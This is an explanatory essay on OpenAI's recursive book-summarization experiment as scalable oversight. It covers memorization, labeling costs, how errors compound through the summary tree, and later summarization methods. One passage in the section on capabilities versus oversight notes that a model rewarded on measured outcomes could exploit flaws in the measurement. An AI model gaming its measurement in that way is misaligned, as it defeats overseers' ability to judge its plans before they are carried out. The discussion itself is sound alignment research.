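The question-answering model in the main test was smaller and did much worse without a summary, so it relied on the summaries' content. But a fine-tuned GPT-3 wrote the summaries, and it may have taken some of that content from memory instead of from the book. When the team changed the names of many characters in a Harry Potter book, including Voldemort's, the summarization model still turned "you-know-who" back into Voldemort. BookSum has the same problem, because its books are old and famous. Wu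 and colleagues could not rule out an overlap with GPT-3's training data, although the trees they looked through seemed to follow the books.

How much a model remembers depends on the model and the book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* and found that most models had not memorized most of them, even in part. Llama 3.1 70B, however, could reproduce the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from its opening words. But to fake a summary, a model only has to know the plot, which it could have learned from reviews and study guides.

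Newer models can take in a whole book at once, but they can also summarize a famous book in detail from memory. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 25 classics, sometimes with the full text and sometimes from memory. The same two models then rated the summaries for completeness. Summaries written with the text did better on average, but for *Ulysses*, *The Count of Monte Cristo* and a few others, the summaries from memory often did better. The ratings covered completeness, not accuracy, so some of the extra detail may have been wrong. Even so, a good summary of a famous book is poor evidence that a model can summarize, because the model may be relying on what it already learned about the book.

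The Goodreads test deserves more weight than either benchmark because its books were new and its judges had read them. Even so, the model's memory of older books made at least one summary worse. One of the 40 books was a prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy, and a labeler noticed that the model had mentioned characters from the trilogy who don't appear in the prequel. Catching this error required having read the prequel.

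### The hours saved

On average, a labeler took more than 12 hours to read a book and more than another hour to write its summary. For a task from the tree, reading the text and writing a summary generally took 10 to 15 minutes, as did a set of three comparisons. The figure of "over 50 times" comes from dividing 13 hours by 15 minutes, which gives 52. Wu and colleagues collected about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons in total. They estimated that labelers could have summarized at most 2,000 different books in the same amount of time.

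This saves time on each label, but supervising every task in a book would still take longer than summarizing the book directly. If people wrote a summary for every task in an average book's tree, the 200 leaves would take about 22 hours and the composition tasks another 4 to 6. That is roughly twice as long as reading the book and writing one summary. The method saves time overall because people label only a few tasks from each book and the model does the rest.

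The factor of 50 also assumes that a labeler reads a whole book to produce a single label. Someone who has spent 12 hours reading a novel could compare many summaries of it, as the labelers in the Goodreads test did. If they made 20 comparisons at 4 minutes each, each comparison would take 40 minutes including its share of the reading time, about ten times as long as a comparison in the tree. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sharing the reading time could save a lot, but they found it hard to get labelers to write several distinct summaries of one book. A model would also learn less from 20 comparisons on one book than from 20 on different books.

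No experiment shows how much training on the other 2,000 books would have helped. The 2021 model could not have processed them whole, and the team thought that training on complete books would probably have been infeasible with simple methods. The estimate therefore compares only the cost of two kinds of label, not how good a model each would produce for the same money.

The saving also doesn't account for checking the final summary against the book, which labelers didn't do during training because they saw only the model-written summaries it was based on. If those had the wrong girl dying in the crash, a final summary that repeated the mistake would look accurate, and one that got it right would look wrong. Only the Goodreads test could catch such a mistake, and it took 80 readings of complete books. Reading the books and writing summaries of them took more than 1,000 hours.

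## In what sense was this recursive reward modeling?

Wu and colleagues call the book project a specific case of iterated amplification, except that a fixed program does the splitting and training starts from the leaves instead of using the whole tree. They add that it can count as recursive reward modeling if the lower summaries are meant to help a person evaluate the higher ones.

| | Recursive reward modeling | Iterated amplification | Book experiment |
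|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the split | The evaluation of an output | The question itself | The text, for both writing and evaluation |
| Who chooses the split | The user, perhaps with a model's advice | The person coordinating the copies | A fixed program |
| Human contribution | Judging the whole output, with help | Splitting the question and combining the answers | Writing or comparing summaries of a short input |
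| Order of training | Simplest tasks first, or all together | The whole tree | Leaves first, then upward |
| End product | A model that does the whole task | A model that answers the whole question directly | A model that handles one node at a time |

### What carried over from the proposal

Suppose a labeler is comparing two summaries of the first twentieth of a novel. They haven't read those pages, but they can choose the better one within minutes by reading ten or so short summaries a model wrote of the same pages. In the notation of Leike and colleagues, that model is A₁, which learned from people who could judge its work unaided. The model that combines the short summaries is A₂, and a typical book needs two more levels above that.

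As Leike and colleagues expected, each piece of feedback covered more as the chain grew. A comparison covers about 600 tokens of the novel at a leaf, 6,000 to 7,800 at height 1, and about 120,000 at the top. The labeler spends roughly the same time on a comparison at the top as on one at a leaf, though it covers about 200 times as much text.

Leike and colleagues had allowed for copies of one agent playing different sides in an adversarial game. The book experiment also used copies of one model, at every height, but they had no opposing roles. If the model tended to misread irony, every copy probably did too, and none had the job of finding fault with another's summary.

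Starting at the leaves departs from amplification but not from recursive reward modeling, which begins with A₁. Leike and colleagues suggested joint training so that each agent would learn from the kind of input it would later receive. The book project moved partway toward this in its last phase, when the training tasks came from every level of the tree.

### A split that nobody could change

Wu and colleagues describe a more flexible general procedure than the one they used. A model receives a task and either answers it or generates one simpler subtask to be answered first. Given that answer, it returns to the original task and makes the same choice again. Their example is a research report on climate change interventions. The first subtask might be to list the most promising interventions, which might in turn require finding out how effective it is to reduce food waste. Because the model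 generates subtasks one at a time, each can depend on the earlier answers.

In the book version, the program always has the model summarize the next chunk, whatever the earlier summaries contain. If one of them mentions a stranger returning a ring, the model can't add a subtask to find out who the stranger is.

The labeler can't ask either, and this is a larger difference from recursive reward modeling than the lack of a learned split. Leike and colleagues explain the role of a helper with an analogy from logic. In ordinary reward modeling, an agent looks for an output x that the user will approve:

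∃x. φ(x)

The symbol ∃ means "there exists", and φ(x) is true if the user approves of x. Adding a helper gives

∃x ∀y. φ(x, y)

where ∀ means "for all". Now A₂ proposes x, A₁ responds with some assistance y, and the user judges x in the light of y. If x is a plan and y is an objection to it, a good plan has to survive every objection that A₁ could raise. The user also judges how useful y was for assessing x, and A₁ learns from that.

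In the book experiment, the lower-level summaries that helped labelers evaluate a higher-level summary were written before it and stayed the same whatever it claimed. A labeler who doubted a sentence could compare it with those summaries but couldn't get help directed at that doubt. Labelers had also graded the lower-level summaries only as summaries, not on whether they would help someone catch a mistake at a higher level.

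### No single model for the whole book

The book project left out distillation, the step of iterated amplification in which a model learns to produce alone what a person and several copies of it worked out together. Here, that would have meant training one model to summarize a whole book directly. Wu and colleagues considered this but did not do it because it would have required a very large context window. It would not have saved much computation either, since most of the computation goes into the leaf tasks, which summarize sections of the original text. Their finished system therefore still needed about 224 summaries to produce one for an average book.

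The omission also made the labelers' job easier, which matters for oversight. Recursive reward modeling splits up only the evaluation, but the book experiment used the same tree for writing the summaries too. The model therefore based each higher-level summary on the same lower-level summaries that the labeler had, apart from anything it remembered or made up.

A model that read the whole book could write a true and important sentence about something every lower-level summary left out. A labeler with only those summaries would have to reject the sentence or accept it without checking. Recursive reward modeling is meant for outputs like this, where the model has information its supervisor lacks, but labelers in the book experiment got very little practice evaluating them.

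### When lower summaries count as the truth

The largest departure from recursive reward modeling was in the question labelers answered. They judged each summary only against its direct input, which in every composition task consisted of model-written summaries rather than the book's text.

Suppose that in a novel about two sisters, Clara burns their mother's letters while Ruth watches from the stairs. The passage mostly says "she", and the model's leaf summary gets the wrong sister: "Ruth burns her mother's letters." The next leaf summary is correct: "Their father sends Ruth away." At height 1, the model produces two candidates:

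- "Ruth burns her mother's letters, so her father sends her away."
- "Clara burns their mother's letters, but their father sends Ruth away."

Under the rules of the experiment, the labeler should choose the sentence that blames Ruth, even if they know the novel. That sentence is false, but the input fully supports it and contradicts the true one. The reward model then learns to score the false sentence higher, and reinforcement learning makes sentences like it more likely.

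In an appendix, Wu and colleagues say that the labeler would ideally have judged each summary against the whole stretch of the book it covers. The existing model would act as a "helper model" by summarizing the parts, and the labeler could still go back to the original text when necessary. A labeler who looked up the scene with the letters would choose the sentence about Clara, so the reward model would be trained on the opposite preference.

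The difference can be written in terms of what the reward model learns to predict. If y is the higher summary, s₁ to sₙ are the lower summaries and T is the original text, then:

experiment: r(y given s₁, …, sₙ)

preferred design: r(y given T, with s₁, …, sₙ as aids)

If the lower summaries contain everything important and no mistakes, the two rewards should rank candidates in much the same way. Otherwise the rankings can differ, because at the top of the tree the preferred reward would measure how well a candidate summarizes the book, while the reward in the experiment measured only how well the model had performed the last step.

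Wu and colleagues gave three reasons for choosing the simpler version. Their pretrained models had limited context windows, the preferred design would have complicated their infrastructure, and it would have made the labelers' task somewhat harder. The limited context was a serious obstacle because the passages behind a height-1 task were three to four times as long as the 2,048-token window. If labelers had consulted those passages, the reward model would have had to predict choices based on text it wasn't given. In the example, it would have learned that people sometimes prefer a summary that contradicts its input, without being able to predict when. Windows that hold a whole novel remove this problem, and some later merging methods return to the source text.

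The preferred design still might not have caught the mistake about the letters. Wu and colleagues imagined labelers consulting the book when the input was contradictory or confusing, but this input is neither. A father might well send his daughter away for burning her mother's letters, so a labeler would have little reason to check. To find errors like this, labelers would also have to look up some claims that seem plausible.

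That would be practical if labelers did it sparingly. Reading one leaf takes about 2.5 minutes, which would add roughly a fifth to the time for a set of comparisons. Reading all the leaves behind a height-1 task would take about half an hour, or two to three times as long as the comparisons. Wu and colleagues thought the design would be especially attractive if the model could also answer questions, since a labeler could then ask who burned the letters. But that answer would also come from a model, which might confuse the same two sisters.

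Labelers in the actual experiment could record that something looked wrong. On composition tasks, they rated the input's coherence as well as the summaries. Wu and colleagues kept these ratings for diagnosis and future experiments but did not train on them.

This makes the "if" in their comparison hard to satisfy. A labeler judging whether one paragraph is a good summary of ten others can read all ten, so they don't need a helper. Each judgment is ordinary reward modeling on short texts, and the process is recursive because those texts are themselves summaries of earlier text. The labels are feedback on a summary of the book only to the extent that the lower summaries are right. In Leike and colleagues' proposal, the user also relies on helpers but still judges the novel itself, and can ask for another report or read the chapter if they distrust the first report.

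### Capabilities or oversight?

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader found the work more interesting for its contribution to AI capabilities than to alignment, and had assumed that the usual incentives of capabilities research had motivated it. Someone from the project replied that the main motive was to run a first experiment in recursive oversight. This fits the paper, in which Wu and colleagues say they are mainly interested in scaling human feedback to hard problems.

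The reply's main argument was that the amount of human data doesn't have to grow with the length of the book, or perhaps grows only logarithmically. The logarithm comes from the shape of the tree. With the largest groups the program allowed, a tree of height h holds 13 × 8^(h−1) leaves, so a book with n leaves needs a height of

h = 1 + log₈(n / 13), rounded up.

An average book, with 200 leaves, needs a tree of height 3, and a book ten times as long needs one of height 4. If people label a fixed number of tasks at each height, the longer book needs only a quarter more labels, because it has five levels of tasks, counting the leaves, instead of four. The models trained only on the first subtree succeeded, which suggests that the extra level might need no new labels.

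The same reply conceded that this way of splitting would probably produce worse summaries than training a model on whole books directly, although nobody had tried that. It said good summaries would eventually need richer splits. For example, if a character appears in chapter 2 but not in the summary of chapter 1, the model should be able to ask a copy that has read chapter 1 who they are. The reply added that, in retrospect, the team should probably have gone straight to splits of this kind.

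Richer splits matter for more than the quality of summaries. If developers can't break the evaluation of a complicated plan into parts, they have to rely on something they can measure about the whole. They might reward a model because its plan scored well once carried out, even though they would rather have judged the plan beforehand. A plan can score well by exploiting a flaw in the measurement, and by the time developers see the score, the model has already carried out the plan.

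The reply also accepted that getting a model with a 2,048-token window to summarize books was more about capabilities than alignment. A better test of oversight would use the longest text the model can read in full and have people judge its work with help. That was hard to arrange with GPT-3, because a person reading at the labelers' usual pace could read enough text to fill its window in under nine minutes and would hardly have needed help.

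## Where do errors enter, and how do they compound?

In OpenAI's published summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave, but in the play he buys it to kill himself. The mistake probably started with the lines in which he tells the poison to come with him "to Juliet's grave; for there must I use thee," which are easy to misunderstand when read alone. No later step corrected it, and it takes up nearly a tenth of the final 116-word summary.

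Wu and colleagues also found that summaries of whole books scored significantly lower than summaries from any individual task in the tree, which they attributed to errors accumulating at each level. But part of the gap probably comes from a stricter standard, because only the labelers who had read the books could mark a summary down for repeating a mistake from its input.

### Errors at the leaves

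When summarizing a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks the main character for her hand, the model wrote that he had proposed marriage. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wanted a dance, but the model had only the passage and some earlier summaries.

If a summary mistakes an invitation to dance for a marriage proposal, the mistake is more likely to survive than the truth. The next composition task would probably drop the invitation as a small detail, but a model that has learned to keep important information will keep a marriage proposal. The same goes for a false plan to murder Juliet. Shortening a text removes many small mistakes along with small facts, but mistakes that sound important tend to remain.

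Some leaf summaries contain no mistakes but still cause errors later because they omit a detail that only a later chapter makes important. Suppose chapter 2 of a mystery mentions that a guest is left-handed, and chapter 30 reveals that the murderer is left-handed. A labeler who had seen only chapter 2 would rightly prefer a summary without this detail, so more training on the leaf task would make the omission more likely. Wu and colleagues give mystery novels as an example of books where such omissions are hard to avoid.

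A theme can disappear in the same way. In some novels, love or resentment builds through small signs in many chapters. Each sign is too minor for a chapter summary, so the book's summary never mentions the feeling, even if the whole novel is about it. Wu and colleagues think a learned way of splitting the task might help with some of these problems, but perhaps not with this one. In the dance example, a model could ask what the man wanted. A model could catch a theme only if every leaf task included a question about it, and someone would have to think of that question before the model had read the book.

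### Errors in combining summaries

Labelers reported confusion between characters more than any other problem. The model attributed actions to the wrong characters, misstated relationships, and sometimes gave the protagonist the name of a minor character or even of the author. Unclear pronouns and long dialogues contributed to the confusion, and joining summaries together probably made it worse.

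For example, the 175-billion-parameter imitation model's summary of *Big Summer* merges two characters. It opens with Christina, who is raising a baby in a cottage by the sea. Christina then gets a job with a fashion designer and announces it on Instagram, but in the novel it is Daphne, an influencer, who does this. Each task's input includes earlier summaries from the same depth, so a wrong name can spread to later summaries at that depth as well as up the tree.

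A reinforcement learning model made the opposite mistake with *Transcendent Kingdom*, splitting one character into two. The narrator's brother, Nana, dies of an overdose. In the model's summary, a brother called Buzz dies of a heroin overdose, and in the next paragraph Nana is injured playing basketball and also dies of a heroin overdose. If lower summaries use two names for one person, the model has little chance of matching them when it combines the summaries. The novel also jumps around in time, which the models generally handled badly.

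A summary can get the events right without explaining how they fit together. Wu and colleagues say their summaries often read like lists of events. In *The Vanishing Half*, Stella, a light-skinned Black woman, hides her background from her white husband. The model's summary, which scored 5 out of 7 for accuracy, includes her lie to him about her parents' deaths but omits the background she is hiding. A summary of *A Promised Land*, Barack Obama's memoir, left out his presidency. More reinforcement learning on the final summary could in theory help, but the team found training at the higher levels difficult.

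A composition task can sometimes correct a false statement, because another summary in its input may contradict it. It can't restore something that all of them left out. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply a general rule about this, the data processing inequality, to models that pass messages to one another. If Y is the correct answer, C is the full text and M is a summary that a model writes from C, then

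I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The summary can reveal at most as much about the answer as the text does. The rule assumes that everything in M comes from C. A model that remembers a book from its training can add facts that its input lacks, as when GPT-3 turned "you-know-who" back into Voldemort, but with a new book it can only guess.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) concludes that a tree is worth building only if something limits how much one reader can take in, because a reader who has every leaf's output can do at least as well as one who has only a digest of them. These proofs assume an ideal reader. *PACE* (2026) gives two conditions for a single model to do at least as well as a group in practice: it gets as many reasoning tokens as the group, and its reasoning doesn't get worse as its input gets longer.

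### Errors in training

Training adds another problem, because in each round the model learns to combine summaries that an earlier model wrote. When the finished model summarizes a book, it has to combine its own summaries, which are different. This is called auto-induced distributional shift, because changes to the model also change the inputs it later receives. For example, if the new model writes shorter leaf summaries than the old one, its composition tasks will contain shorter summaries than the ones it trained on.

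The effect is stronger later in the book and especially higher in the tree, where more of the input comes from the model. Wu and colleagues did not measure it systematically, but they found that further training on leaves generally improved the ratings at height 1, so the benefit of better inputs apparently outweighed the harm from their unfamiliarity.

Poor input summaries also weaken the signal a reward model gets from labelers' comparisons. When labelers rated the input summaries as less coherent, they agreed less about which of two new summaries was better. This was a reason for starting at the bottom of the tree, and it may also help explain why training on the full tree brought no improvement.

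It is harder to explain why the last 175-billion-parameter model was worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues consider several possibilities:

- They had done little tuning of the largest models' training settings because each run cost so much computation.
- Leaves made up only about a third of the tasks in reinforcement learning on the full tree, although they are the vast majority of the tasks in a real book. The best full-tree model had indeed become worse at lower heights and better at higher ones. But the last model was worse at every height, which fits this explanation poorly, unless its weaker leaf summaries made its work higher up look worse than it was.
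- The imitation model or the reward model might have deteriorated. The team checked both on tasks low in the tree and found no significant decline. The reward model could still have misjudged the new kinds of summary that appeared during reinforcement learning.
- There might have been a bug in the training code, or the run might have been unlucky.

The researchers say they have no good hypothesis for why more full-tree data made the model worse. They would have had to repeat the run several times to rule out chance. The result suggests that training at the upper levels can go wrong, but it doesn't show that recursion was the cause.

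### How quickly do losses add up?

A toy calculation shows how much four rounds of summarizing can lose. Suppose a fact is in the book, and each step keeps it with probability 0.8 if the step below kept it. A typical book needs one leaf step and three composition steps, so the fact reaches the final summary with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41.

A book ten times as long needs a fourth step, which lowers the probability that the fact survives to 0.33. To raise that probability to 0.8, each step would have to keep the fact with a probability of about 0.95.

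The calculation assumes that every fact is equally likely to survive a step and that the steps are independent. In practice, some facts are more important than others, and a step is more likely to keep a fact that the previous step kept. Suppose half the facts are major, with a 0.95 probability of surviving each step, and half are minor, with a 0.65 probability. The average at the first step is still 0.8, but 81 percent of the major facts and 18 percent of the minor ones reach the top, or 50 percent overall. A good summary should lose minor facts more often than major ones.

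Repetition also makes a fact less likely to be lost. If three leaves mention the same fact and each leaf summary independently omits it with probability 0.2, at least one summary will keep it with probability 0.992. Repetition doesn't help when the model omits something for the same reason everywhere. For example, small signs of resentment could appear in all 200 leaves, and every summary could omit them because each sign is too minor.

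Omissions can also cause further omissions. If a summary has already left out a locked drawer, the key that turns up later looks trivial and will probably be left out too. The damage from false statements can spread much further. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, measured this by having a language model keep an account's running balance. After every five transactions, a fresh copy of the model took over with a note from the previous one. Some transactions were fees, which took a percentage of the current balance. The copies got 7 percent of the fees wrong in the first ten transactions, but 72 percent after the fiftieth. They were still as good at calculating percentages, but they usually started from a wrong balance. When the balance before a late fee was right, they got only 3 of 55 fees wrong, compared with 283 of 340 when it was already wrong.

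Errors also build up in ordinary prose. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), small changes of wording and fact accumulated as a model repeatedly translated a news article into Thai and back. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) warn that repeatedly merging summaries can amplify hallucinations.

Errors don't have to accumulate if each step can be made reliable enough. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues had language models solve a Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves disks between pegs, that took more than a million steps. The models made no mistakes. With an error rate of one in a million per step, they would have had about a 35 percent chance of finishing without one. Meyerson and colleagues gave each step to a separate model call, asked for each move repeatedly until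 one answer led by enough votes, and discarded outputs whose form suggested an error.

Voting could help somewhat with summaries. If the model wrote three summaries of each input and kept any fact that appeared in at least two, a fact's chance of surviving one step would rise from 0.8 to 0.896, and its chance of surviving four steps from 0.41 to 0.64. This again assumes that omissions are independent. If all three summaries turn the dance into a marriage proposal, the vote keeps the mistake. The puzzle also had the advantage that each step passed on the exact position of every disk, whereas a summary has to leave things out.

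### Three sources of loss

So far, the arithmetic doesn't distinguish a bad summary from a task that was a bad candidate for splitting. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, which they revised in 2026, separate the two. In their setup, several copies of a model, the workers, each read one chunk of a long text and write a report. Another copy, the manager, combines the reports into an answer. The system's fidelity, written ρ, is its score divided by the score of a correct answer, and it is the product of three ratios:

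ρ_system = ρ_task × ρ_aggregator × ρ_model

Task fidelity is the share of the ideal score that the best possible manager could get from the best possible reports. It falls below 1 if the answer depends on connections that reports on separate chunks can't convey. Aggregator fidelity compares the real manager's score with the best possible manager's when both have perfect reports. Model fidelity compares the real manager's score on the workers' actual reports with its score on perfect ones.

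Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If the loss L is −log ρ, then

L_system = L_task + L_aggregator + L_model.

Suppose the three fidelities are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8. The system keeps 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.684 of the ideal score. With natural logarithms, the losses are 0.105, 0.051 and 0.223, which add up to 0.380, and e^(−0.380) = 0.684. The workers, whose fidelity is 0.8, cause the largest loss, but even perfect workers would only raise the score to 0.855 of the ideal because the other two losses would remain.

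The equation is true by definition because the intermediate scores cancel out. It is useful for diagnosis, but only if someone knows what the best possible reports would contain, which isn't always clear. For example, the marriage proposal may be only partly a task loss. The passage didn't show what the man wanted, but a careful worker could have written that he asks for her hand "[maybe]" in marriage, using the square brackets that Wu and colleagues' labelers used for doubt. A manager with the rest of the chapter might then have worked out what he wanted, in which case part of the loss is due to the model.

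Xu and colleagues distinguish three situations:

- In the trivial regime, all the losses are small, and it makes little difference how someone splits the text.
- In the "silo effect" regime, task loss dominates. Better workers can't make up for the connections that splitting removed.
- In the "brain fog" regime, model loss dominates, because a model that reads the whole text at once gets confused. Splitting helps most here.

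### Results on six tasks

Xu and colleagues tested these ideas on six tasks with inputs of 128,000 tokens, about the length of an average book in the OpenAI project. They varied the chunk size from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The table compares two models' scores on the whole text with their scores at the best chunk size. Scores are F1 (overlap with the correct answer) for the open questions, ROUGE for the summaries, and accuracy for the other tasks.

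| Task | GPT-4o mini, whole text | GPT-4o mini, split | Llama 3.1 70B, whole text | Llama 3.1 70B, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the value that belongs to a key | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Find, say, the second smallest number in a list | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Answer open questions | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
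| Summarize | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Name a masked character in a dialogue | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Splitting helped on five of the six tasks. On the number task, both of these models with splitting also beat GPT-4o, a stronger model, which scored 0.33 on the whole list. Picking the best chunk size after seeing the results somewhat overstates the benefit of splitting, but on the open questions, trying each size on just five texts was enough to find one that matched the best score. The summarization result is the most relevant to books but also the least convincing, because ROUGE is a poor measure of long summaries and GPT-4o mini gained only 0.02.

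In the dialogue task, the model reads a script in which one character's name is hidden and has to identify that character. The clues are often far apart: one scene might show that the character has a sister, and another might show whose sister she is. Llama's score rose from 0.04 with chunks of 1,000 tokens to 0.17 with chunks of 64,000. Xu and colleagues conclude that task loss dominates. The trend fits that conclusion, but Llama scored only 0.18 with the whole script, so the task was hard for these models even without splitting. Splitting might lower a stronger model's score much more.

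A common remedy is to let neighboring chunks overlap so that fewer connections fall across a boundary, but this can only help with clues that are close together. With an overlap of 1,000 tokens, Llama's scores on the dialogue task didn't change, and its score on the open questions with 16,000-token chunks fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

Instructions made more difference. Suppose the task is to find the second smallest number in a list split into two chunks, one containing 1, 2, 9 and the other 4, 6, 8. If each worker reports the second smallest number in its chunk, the manager gets 2 and 6, and if it follows the same instruction it answers 6. If each worker reports its two smallest numbers, the manager gets 1, 2, 4 and 6 and can find the correct answer, 2. Xu and colleagues had another model, the planner, rewrite the instructions this way, which clearly improved scores on the number task and the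 multiple-choice questions.

They count the improvement as a reduction in aggregator loss. But the new instructions also changed what the workers reported, and with the old reports even a perfect manager couldn't have been sure of the answer, so by their own definitions some of that loss is task loss. This is encouraging for book summaries, because it means task loss may depend on what the leaves report and not only on the book. But it is harder to plan what the leaves should report for a book. A planner can work out what to collect to find the second smallest number in a list before reading the list, while the important details of a mystery depend on how it ends.

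### Does splitting always win on a long enough text?

Xu and colleagues also prove that, under two assumptions, splitting a long enough text produces less loss than having a single model read all of it. The first is that the single model's loss grows faster than linearly with the text's length. The second is that each fixed-size chunk adds at most a constant amount of loss, including the loss from combining the reports. The loss from splitting then grows at most linearly, so the single model's loss eventually exceeds it.

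Whether splitting a text reduces the total loss depends on how fast the loss grows with length. If the loss is proportional to the length raised to a power α, splitting the text into quarters multiplies the total loss by 4^(1−α). This cuts the loss to a quarter if α is 2, leaves it unchanged if α is 1, and doubles it if α is one half. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a similar threshold for long outputs, where splitting also helps if an exponent α is greater than 1.

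Xu and colleagues' scores allow a rough test of whether the loss grows faster than the length. If it does, it should more than double when the length doubles from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. The table shows the negative natural logarithm of the accuracy.

| Model | Task | Loss at 64,000 tokens | Loss at 128,000 tokens | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Look up a value | 0 | 0 | none |
| GPT-4o | Find a number | 0.62 | 1.11 | 1.8 times |
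| GPT-4o mini | Look up a value | 0.15 | 0.51 | 3.4 times |
| GPT-4o mini | Find a number | 0.99 | 2.21 | 2.2 times |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Look up a value | 0.09 | 1.90 | 20 times |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Find a number | 0.94 | 2.41 | 2.6 times |

The two weaker models fit the assumption over this range, but GPT-4o didn't. It looked up values perfectly at every length, so splitting the text couldn't improve its score. On the number task, its loss grew a little more slowly than the length. The assumption also can't hold at every length on a multiple-choice test, because guessing among four answers is right a quarter of the time however long the text is.

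The measured error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, arithmetic problems placed after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The model got about 5 percent of the answers wrong at every length. But the instructions at the top asked for a final line in a set format, and at the greatest length the model left that line out of a quarter of its responses.

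Their own analysis shows that splitting can help under a weaker condition. It compares what a model gains from a fresh, short context with what it loses by starting from notes handed to it. If accuracy doesn't fall with length, splitting never helps, because each handoff only adds to the loss. If accuracy falls and then levels off, splitting helps on long enough tasks as long as the total gain from a fresh start is greater than the loss from one handoff. Suppose a handoff adds 0.02 to the loss and a fresh context reduces it by 0.005 at each step. Handing off after every step makes things worse, but handing off after every five steps reduces the loss by 0.025, which is more than the 0.02 the handoff adds.

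They tested this on the account balances, running both systems on 100 ledgers of each length. They calculated how often each system should process a whole ledger correctly, leaving out the fees, from the single copy's error rates at each step of those runs and separate measurements of handoffs. They chose the method only after all the runs, but it used no results from the system with handoffs.

| Transactions | One copy, predicted | One copy, observed | Handoff every five, predicted | Handoff every five, observed |
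|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

All the predictions were within 9 percentage points of the results, which is good for a model that treats errors as independent. The single copy did slightly better than predicted on the shorter ledgers, as it would if its errors were concentrated in a few hard ones. Anchan and Sen estimated that splitting starts to outperform a single copy at about 10 transactions, but they didn't test any ledgers that short. They expect this threshold to be higher for models that handle long inputs better, so results for GPT-4o or gpt-oss-20b are weak evidence of where it lies for the best models of 2026.

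A system that splits the work can outperform one that doesn't and still do badly. With 100 transactions, the system with handoffs beat the single copy but failed on 89 of 100 ledgers. The proof by Xu and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it allows the loss from splitting to keep growing with the length of the text. If each of 200 chunks independently kept 99 percent of the score, the system would keep only 13 percent.

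The assumption about chunks is also doubtful for books. A longer text produces more reports, and a manager that reads them all at once eventually has the same long-input problem as a model that reads the whole text. A tree avoids this by merging the reports in stages, but each stage can lose facts. Splitting can also lose connections between chunks. A text with 20 chunks has 190 pairs of chunks, and one with 200 has 19,900, about a hundred times as many. If any two passages in a mystery might need to be read together, the loss from splitting could grow faster than the book's length.

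## Do later summarization methods avoid these errors?

By 2023, anyone with access to GPT-4 could summarize a book in pieces with a few prompts, without hiring labelers or running reinforcement learning. Programming libraries such as LangChain included ready-made code for this. The new models wrote far better prose than the 2021 model, but they could still lose facts when summarizing summaries. Researchers have since tried other designs, in which the model reads the book in order, returns to the original text, chooses how to split the text, or takes in the whole book at once.

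### Reading in order

The usual method, hierarchical merging, builds the same kind of tree as the 2021 system. In incremental updating, the model reads the chunks in order and revises a single summary as it goes, compressing it whenever it gets too long. This ought to help with some of the 2021 system's errors. The model has a summary of the whole story so far when it reads a new chapter, so it has a better chance of knowing who "she" is. It can also correct what it wrote before if the next pages show that a man wanted a dance and not a wife. The drawback is that any later revision can drop details from chapter 1.

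Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, compared the two methods on 100 books from the previous year, averaging 190,000 tokens each. GPT-4 summarized each book both ways in chunks of 4,096 tokens, so it revised the running summary of an average book about 45 times. Their version of merging was simpler than the one Wu and colleagues used, because the model received earlier summaries only when merging, not when summarizing a chunk.

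Four experienced proofreaders read the summaries, marked whatever confused them and wrote a question about each problem. They marked 840 errors in the updated summaries and 353 in the merged ones. When they checked a sample of one another's marks, they agreed with about 80 percent. Chang and colleagues sorted the errors into eight types, shown here as errors per 100 sentences.

| Error type | Problem in the summary | Updating | Merging |
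|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | Mentions a person, place or object without explaining it | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Event omission | Mentions an event without its key details | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Causal omission | Gives no reason or motive | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Discontinuity | Jumps suddenly in time or perspective | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Duplication | Repeats the same information | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Salience | Includes details that don't matter to the plot | 1.4 | 1.0 |
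| Inconsistency | Contradicts itself | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Language | Has grammatical mistakes or ambiguous wording | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Together, these come to about 22 errors per 100 sentences for updating and 13 for merging. This gap is narrower than that between 840 and 353, apparently because the updated summaries contained more sentences.

The omissions in this table are also different from the ones that a tree of summaries causes. A summary has an error if it mentions a mysterious man without explaining who he is, but not if it never mentions him. A summary can therefore score well by leaving things out, and merging did leave more out. When the same annotators compared pairs of summaries, they preferred the updated one for its level of detail 83 percent of the time and the merged one 11 percent. They preferred merging for structure (59 to 35 percent) and logical consistency (53 to 38 percent).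 Overall, they preferred merging by 54 to 44 percent, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 pairs.

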